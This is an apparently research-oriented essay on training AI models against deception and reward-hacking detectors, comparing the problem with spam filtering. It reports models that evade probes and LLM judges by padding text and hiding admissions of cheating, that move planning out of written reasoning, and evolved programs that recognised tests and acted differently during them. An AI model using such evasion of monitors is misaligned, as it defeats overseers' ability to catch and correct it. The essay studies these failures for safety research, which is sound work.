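Nanda expects training to produce whichever successful behaviour is easiest to learn. If a model can do well on a task only by defeating the detector, the detector has to be very robust. If the model can also do well by behaving as intended, defeating the detector only has to be harder than learning the intended behaviour. This could explain why Gemma learned to retract its false claims while the model in Wong and colleagues' programming task learned to cheat.

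Kaufmann and colleagues apply a similar idea to written reasoning. They split the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the reasoning. The two conflict if reasoning that scores well makes a high-scoring output less likely, as when a monitor penalizes plans to cheat but the tests reward cheating. In their experiments, conflicting rewards made models harder to monitor. They predict no such effect when the two rewards are unrelated, which might be the case when the reasoning is rewarded for being readable.

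*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), by Steven Byrnes, accepts the usual warning against such training but suggests that the human brain avoids the problem. According to Byrnes, the brain learns beliefs from its prediction errors, and innate rewards depend on those beliefs but change only desires, so the rewards don't push a person to believe things just because those beliefs would be rewarded. To copy this design, developers would have to separate the weights that hold a model's beliefs from those that hold its desires, which seems very hard.

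In a reply to Nanda, Bronson Schoen says he is less worried about the research than about how companies will use it. He expects them to adopt any useful method unless someone has shown that it causes obfuscation, and he thinks they should instead have to show that it doesn't. He would be especially worried if someone sold a technique that seemed to fix reward hacking by optimizing against a detector of internal states. Goodfire already sells a platform on which developers can use probes as rewards. Nanda answers that other researchers could easily test a technique like the one Schoen describes for obfuscation. He thinks it would be harder to show that the damaged detector was useful in the first place.

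So far, detectors of internal states have few proven uses. Nanda counts only misuse detection with probes as important. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from FAR.AI, suggests that lie detectors could help train models if they proved robust to optimization, but concludes that the research "is not there yet".

### What makes a held-out detector independent

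Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, draws the line in a different place from Mowshowitz. In a comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he sees no strong principled reason against training on written reasoning. But he insists that developers keep at least one test of what the model is really thinking and never train on it or on "anything remotely similar to it". He considers written reasoning the best candidate for this test, though he would prefer to have several such tests.

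Schoen explains why activations might be the better signal to keep out of training and use only for checking. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the reasoning that led to it and the activations before that, whereas one who trains on activations and stops seeing bad behaviour has nothing earlier to check. Nanda replies that there are many ways to read activations, so if linear probes fail, nonlinear probes or a probe for a different concept might still work.

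Whether the other detectors still work depends on how much their mistakes overlap with those of the detector used in training. Suppose two detectors each miss 100 of 1,000 lies. If their misses are unrelated, only about 10 lies get past both. Now suppose that training against the first detector leaves a model that tells only lies which that detector misses. The second detector's chance of missing such a lie is

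P(second misses | first misses) = P(both miss) / P(first misses)

If the two detectors' misses are unrelated, 10 of the 100 remaining lies get past both, and the second detector still catches 90%. If 60 get past both, the second detector catches only 40%, even though nobody trained against it. The judges that Wong and colleagues held out had this kind of overlap in their misses.

Before training, a developer can estimate how much two detectors' blind spots overlap by running both on the same labelled lies and counting the lies that both miss. But detectors with different blind spots can still fail together if training changes activations that both use. To test for this, researchers could take models with known bad behaviours, train each against one detector, and measure how much the behaviour declines and how much worse the other detectors become at catching what remains.

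Such an experiment needs behaviour that researchers can label. Two detectors' misses might be unrelated on reward hacking but overlap on a subtler kind of deception that nobody has recorded. Fitting new probes after training doesn't ensure independence either. The new probes Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted missed about as many lies as the original detector did.

### When choosing a model becomes training

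A developer can use a held-out detector once, to decide whether to release a finished model. If the model fails, the developer will probably train another. Matt MacDermott, whose argument *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes, thinks this is much safer than putting the detector into the loss. In his example, only 10% of the available training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning roughly one that wants what its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change to the weights would let any misaligned model pass. Bayes' rule gives

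odds(aligned | pass) = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds(aligned)

If the developer discards failed models and tries another idea at random, the odds that the first model to pass is aligned are 9 × 1/9, or even. If the developer instead penalizes failure during training, all the misaligned models may learn to pass. If they do, the 9 falls to 1, and a model that passes has a 10% chance of being aligned.

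*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* makes a similar point using the example of a robot that removes people whose brains show activity in a region linked to anger. If the robot does this over many generations, anger will evolve to occur in a region the robot doesn't know about. But if it does this only once and evolution then stops, the people who remain really are less angry.

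*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that training can also change the second factor, the share of models that are aligned. If training on the test raised that share from 10% to 60%, the test would become useless, but a model would still be more likely to be aligned than one that passed under MacDermott's method, which has a 50% chance. The post suggests that this is most plausible early in training, before a model's values have settled and while it is too weak to fake the test. MacDermott's method also takes 5.6 training runs on average, because only 18% of models pass and the rest are discarded. A company might be unwilling to discard several runs that cost billions of dollars each.

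The runs aren't independent, either, because the same people chose all the training ideas. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its approach produces aligned models half the time, and a 50% chance that it never produces them. With MacDermott's test, a model that passes on the first run has a 75% chance of being aligned. If the first pass comes on the fifth run, the chance is 29%. If it comes on the tenth, the chance is 2%, because nine failures are strong evidence that the approach never works.

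In practice, developers often compare models' scores and keep the best one, which turns the score into a target. Suppose a developer trains three versions of a model and runs a held-out lie detector, which never raises false alarms, on 1,000 replies from each:

| Version | Lies | Share the detector catches | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| B | 120 | 90% | 108 |
| C | 200 | 50% | 100 |

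The developer keeps C, which lies as often as A and more often than B. No gradient or reward depended on the detector, but the choice favoured the version that the detector was worst at judging. If the developer builds the next three versions from C and chooses again, the detector's blind spot can grow. Testing on new questions would correct for a lucky score, but it would not remove the blind spot.

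Choosing among a few models puts far less pressure on a detector than training does. Each of Wong and colleagues' programming runs used 102,400 scores, while the developer in the example used three. Beren Millidge, also cited in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, treats repeated attempts as a multiple comparisons problem, which has standard statistical corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of attempts. A developer who plans 20 attempts and accepts a 10% overall risk of passing a misaligned model would need a test that passes only 0.5% of misaligned models. Millidge also suggests keeping a set of tools that developers never train against, and stopping the process if any of them raises an alarm.

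Developers may also select on a detector's score without meaning to, even if they keep it out of the reward function. OpenAI acknowledged that fixing only the faulty coding tasks its reasoning monitor had flagged could put slight pressure on the model's reasoning, because the loopholes the monitor missed would remain. It had found no evidence of this effect. Feedback from users who can see the reasoning could also put pressure on it. Redwood Research warns that training on examples made in the same way as the developer's tests may teach the model to recognise the tests. Disguised reasoning could also carry over to a new model if developers use an older model's reasoning to start its training.

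### Whether probes are safer to train against than reasoning

Developers already have a partial norm for written reasoning. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended that they prefer, all else equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice". Some researchers think probes are safer to train against than written reasoning. A developer can hold out probes fitted to other layers or examples, and fit new ones after training. But if a model moves its planning out of its written reasoning and into its activations, no monitor that reads only the text will find it. People also rely on reading the reasoning themselves, which they can't do with activations without tools.

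Schoen's argument supports the opposite conclusion, because if training damages the written reasoning, developers may still be able to check the activations. The case for training on probes is stronger today, when reasoning monitors are in wide use and few decisions depend on probes. It will weaken if models do more of their thinking without writing it down, since developers would then need probes to monitor that thinking.

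Penalizing a probe's score can also make a model's written reasoning less revealing. If writing out a plan to cheat tends to raise the probe's score, reinforcement learning will make such plans rarer, as it would with a penalty from a text monitor. Most of the probe experiments so far used models that answered without written reasoning, so they couldn't have detected this effect. Researchers could test for it by training a reasoning model against a probe, then using a text monitor kept out of training to check whether the model still mentions its hacks.

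## How far the comparison with spam holds

The history of spam filtering is a good guide to how detectors fail, but a poorer guide to what a model will do when a developer trains it against one. The two cases compare as follows:

| | Spam filter | Detector used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who adapts | Many senders of varying skill, all with something to sell | One policy, which training pushes towards whatever earns reward |
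| What they can observe | Whether a test message arrives | A reward for each response, or the detector's gradient if its score is part of the loss |
| What a change costs | A weaker sales pitch, or the price of new domains and computers | Reward lost on the task and any KL penalty, but possibly nothing if only the activations change |
| How fast feedback comes | As fast as the sender can mail test accounts and check them | With every response |
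| Who supplies true labels | Recipients | Auditors, or an automatic check if one exists |
| Whether the defender can rewind | Only the filter, since spammers remember what worked | Yes, by restoring an earlier copy of the model |

The amount of feedback can be similar in the two cases. Each of Wong and colleagues' programming runs scored 102,400 responses in about 8 to 12 GPU-hours, while Lowd and Meek's longest search for innocent words took about 69,000 test messages. If the penalty is all-or-nothing, each score gives no more information about the detector than a test message does. But training against a detector produces this feedback automatically, whereas a spammer has to set up the tests.

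### Failures that carry over

In both fields, a detector's accuracy before anyone adapts to it predicts little about how well it works afterward. Lowd and Meek's more accurate spam filter was the one that nine added words could defeat. Two of the judges that Wong and colleagues tested were almost equally accurate before training, but the models trained with them solved quite different shares of the test problems.

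The tricks are similar too. To get past a language-model judge, Wong and colleagues' model did the equivalent of adding good words and using fewer bad ones. A block of explanation followed the code in 29% of the model's hacks, compared with 5% of hacks from unmonitored runs, and 21% printed labelled test cases, also compared with 5%. The judge was slightly more likely to miss hacks with these features. Only 6% of the model's hacks had a comment admitting that the code was broken or inefficient, compared with 42% in unmonitored runs, and the judge was more likely to catch hacks with such comments. All these correlations are weak (0.17 at most), so no single feature had an effect like that of the nine words.

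Padding also works against some probes. In early experiments, Wong and colleagues found that a model could easily evade probes that averaged over the whole response or read only its last token, because its responses grew longer during training. They switched to probes that learn how much weight to give each token. Some spam filters counter the addition of harmless words in a similar way, by scoring each segment of a message separately.

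A fixed detector loses accuracy both when spammers adapt to it and when a model is trained against it, as happened with successive SpamAssassin releases and with Libon and colleagues' frozen probe. Spammers also find errors that follow a pattern, and training also leads models to such errors.

Refitting a detector often restores detection, as it did for Lowd and Meek's spam filters and for Wehner and Fritz's probes after fine-tuning with a probe penalty. But Hollinsworth and colleagues' refitted probes missed about as many lies as the original detector.

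### What the developer can change

A spam filter can make spam unprofitable, but it can't change spammers' aims or make them write mail that people want. Training can change a model's behaviour itself, which counts as improvement rather than gaming in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. Libon and colleagues' adaptive probes made models less harmful and more honest, and Cundy and Gleave's policies were mostly honest when the detector used for labelling was sensitive enough.

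The developer also controls some of the penalties for evasion. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, a stronger KL penalty reduced lying, whereas a mail provider can't penalize spammers for departing from honest prose. But some evasion may bring the policy no penalty, because its activations can shift while its text stays the same. A spammer's disguise always has to appear in the message or in how the spammer sends it.

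Another difference puts the developer at a disadvantage. Old filters kept catching much of the spam because many senders never adapted. But all deployed copies of a model share a single policy, so if the model learns during training to exploit a blind spot in the detector, every copy can do so.

Developers have an advantage over email providers because they can restore an earlier copy of the model, which removes whatever evasion it has learned since. Spammers still know how to beat last month's filter if a provider reinstalls it. But the benefit of rewinding may depend on repeating a training run almost exactly, as it did for Wong and colleagues' in-domain probe. A developer who keeps rewinding until a detector stops flagging the model is also selecting models by that detector's score.

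The developer can also read every activation, so it can measure representation drift without knowing which texts are deceptive. In the run where Wong and colleagues' model never hacked but the probe's flags almost disappeared, the average drift had reached −0.2 by the end. Monitoring drift would have warned the developer even though the responses looked fine. A provider can't do the same, because it sees a spammer's methods only through the messages.

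Measuring drift can't reveal semantic evasion, which appeared first in Wong and colleagues' runs. To fix a detector that misses this kind of evasion, a developer needs correctly labeled examples of what it missed.

### Who recognises a miss

Mail providers get such examples from recipients. Rounthwaite describes a collection of more than two million Hotmail messages from April to June 2003, all classified by hand. Most users supply very little data, so filters rely on pooling everyone's reports, according to *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, 2009).

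These labels aren't very accurate. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (2009), Cormack and Kołcz report that users' labels contain more errors than the best filters make, even when those filters are trained on the labels. They still consider such labels appropriate for training. *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (2008) warns that mistaken or malicious feedback can harm filters. Unrelated mistakes largely cancel out across millions of reports, unlike coordinated false reports.

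Recipients can usually recognise spam because an advertisement has to be visible to sell anything, whereas deception works only if its target doesn't recognise it. Phishing is an intermediate case. In workplace exercises in 2023, more than 20% of users reported simulated phishing messages, but among users who clicked, only just over 10% reported them (IT Brew, 2024, citing Verizon's annual study of data breaches). Someone who falls for real phishing may find out when money disappears, but a user who accepts a plausible false answer from a chatbot may never learn that it was false.

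Auditors can look for deception that users miss, but they may not know how to label it even with the full transcript. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. They argue that researchers don't yet have the labeled examples needed to test a detector for it, because labeling an example requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals.

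One example from Smith and colleagues comes from MASK, the honesty benchmark that Libon and colleagues used. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that it was, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone. Auditors would end up with different probes depending on whether they labeled such answers as lies or as fiction.

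The obvious substitutes for human judgment also have problems. A developer could take labels from the model's written reasoning, but any deception that the model didn't write down would be labeled honest, and a probe refitted on those labels might learn to detect only written deception. A developer could also train a model to hold a known false belief and lie about it, but someone would still have to check that the model holds the belief, which is hard if the model has learned to hide what it believes.

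The successful refits so far mostly involve behaviour that is easier to label. Wehner and Fritz could label replies with a text classifier because toxicity is visible in the text. Wong and colleagues could label every hack automatically because they had built the loophole themselves. Neither method would work for an unanticipated lie that looks like an honest answer, which is the case where developers most need a detector of internal states.

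### How many labels each defender gets

Suppose a spam filter and a deception detector have each missed 10,000 cases of a new kind. Users report 20% of the missed spam, about the rate in the phishing exercises, and auditors find 1% of the missed deception. Assume for now that every label is correct and arrives before the next refit, and that every miss is equally likely to be found. The labelled misses are:

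spam: 10,000 × 0.20 = 2,000

deception: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

The 20% may be too high for ordinary mail, and the 1% is only an illustration. But the volume of mail makes up for a low reporting rate. If 15 million unwanted messages reach Gmail inboxes each day, the highest number consistent with Google's figures, a reporting rate of 1% would still produce 150,000 labels a day. Deception may be much rarer. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive and the detector misses a tenth of those, 100 million replies would produce 10,000 misses and the auditors' 100 labels.

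A hundred labels might be enough to refit a probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim's probes learned something useful from ten or fewer positive examples when they also had many negative ones. If ten positive examples are enough, the spam filter will have missed about 50 cases before it is refitted, and the deception detector about 1,000.

The developer also needs labels to check whether the refit worked, and labels used for fitting can't be reused for testing. If the new detector actually catches 90% of such cases, a test on 100 labelled cases would typically measure that rate to within about 6 percentage points, and a test on 2,000 to within about 1.3. Cundy and Gleave note that when deception is very rare, a developer may have to train the detector on text from other sources and hope that it generalizes. In the follow-up to their study, one such probe generalized poorly.

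The least realistic assumption is that every missed lie is equally likely to be found. Suppose 2,000 of the missed lies are clumsy and 8,000 are subtle, and auditors find 5% of the clumsy ones and none of the subtle ones. They still have 100 labels, all for clumsy lies. A refitted detector might then catch every clumsy lie and miss all 8,000 subtle ones. Doubling the auditors' success rate would give them 200 labels of the same kind. If the detector's score then feeds into training, only the clumsy lies lose reward, so the refit could make the remaining deception harder to find.

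This problem also affects spam filtering, because users report obvious spam more readily than clever fraud. It is milder there because spam that nobody recognises as an offer earns nothing, which limits how subtle spam can get, while successful deception has no such limit.

### Adaptation without intentions

The adaptation described here requires only variation, feedback that depends on the detector, and a way for successful variants to become more common. It doesn't require planning, so the comparison with spam can hold even though spammers study filters and plan ways around them, while gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, has no intentions.

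Suppose 1% of spam uses a disguise that gets through 90% of the time, while other spam gets through 10% of the time. Senders know nothing about the filter and send more of whatever got through. Each round multiplies the odds that a spam message uses the disguise by 9, so the disguise's share of spam rises from 1% to 8%, then 45%, then 88%. Reinforcement learning increases the share of bad responses that a detector misses in the same way, although nothing in the process represents the aim of fooling a detector.

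*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts a case in which evolution produced the same result. A researcher named Ofria was studying small programs that copied themselves and mutated. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, Ofria tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that outpaced its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test, which always used the same inputs, and to stop copying themselves during it.

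Ofria then made the test use the same random inputs as the normal environment. Some programs began to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, which gave them a fair chance of passing the test and still let them copy themselves faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the normal environment and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

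Spammers have intentions and gradient descent doesn't, which leads to some differences. Spammers can prepare for a filter that doesn't exist yet, or send messages that gain nothing now in order to weaken a filter for later. Training that rewards each response separately gives a response no credit for such later benefits. Gradient descent also strengthens honest responses just as readily as deceptive ones if the honest ones earn more reward.

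The trained model might come to reason about its monitors, even though the algorithm that trained it doesn't. Smith and colleagues distinguish deception that is a conditioned response from deception that depends on what the deceiver thinks its target believes. They discuss a model whose monitor penalized explicit mentions of nationality. The model learned to describe loan applicants of certain nationalities more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. The model could have planned this, but they think a simple learned habit is more likely.

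Researchers can investigate whether a model evades detection out of habit or by reasoning about its monitors by changing what they tell it about its monitor and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. A habit would stay the same until further training altered it, so a refitted detector could catch it in the meantime. A model that reasoned about its monitors could change its approach as soon as it learned of a new one, and would then resemble a spammer more closely than gradient descent does.
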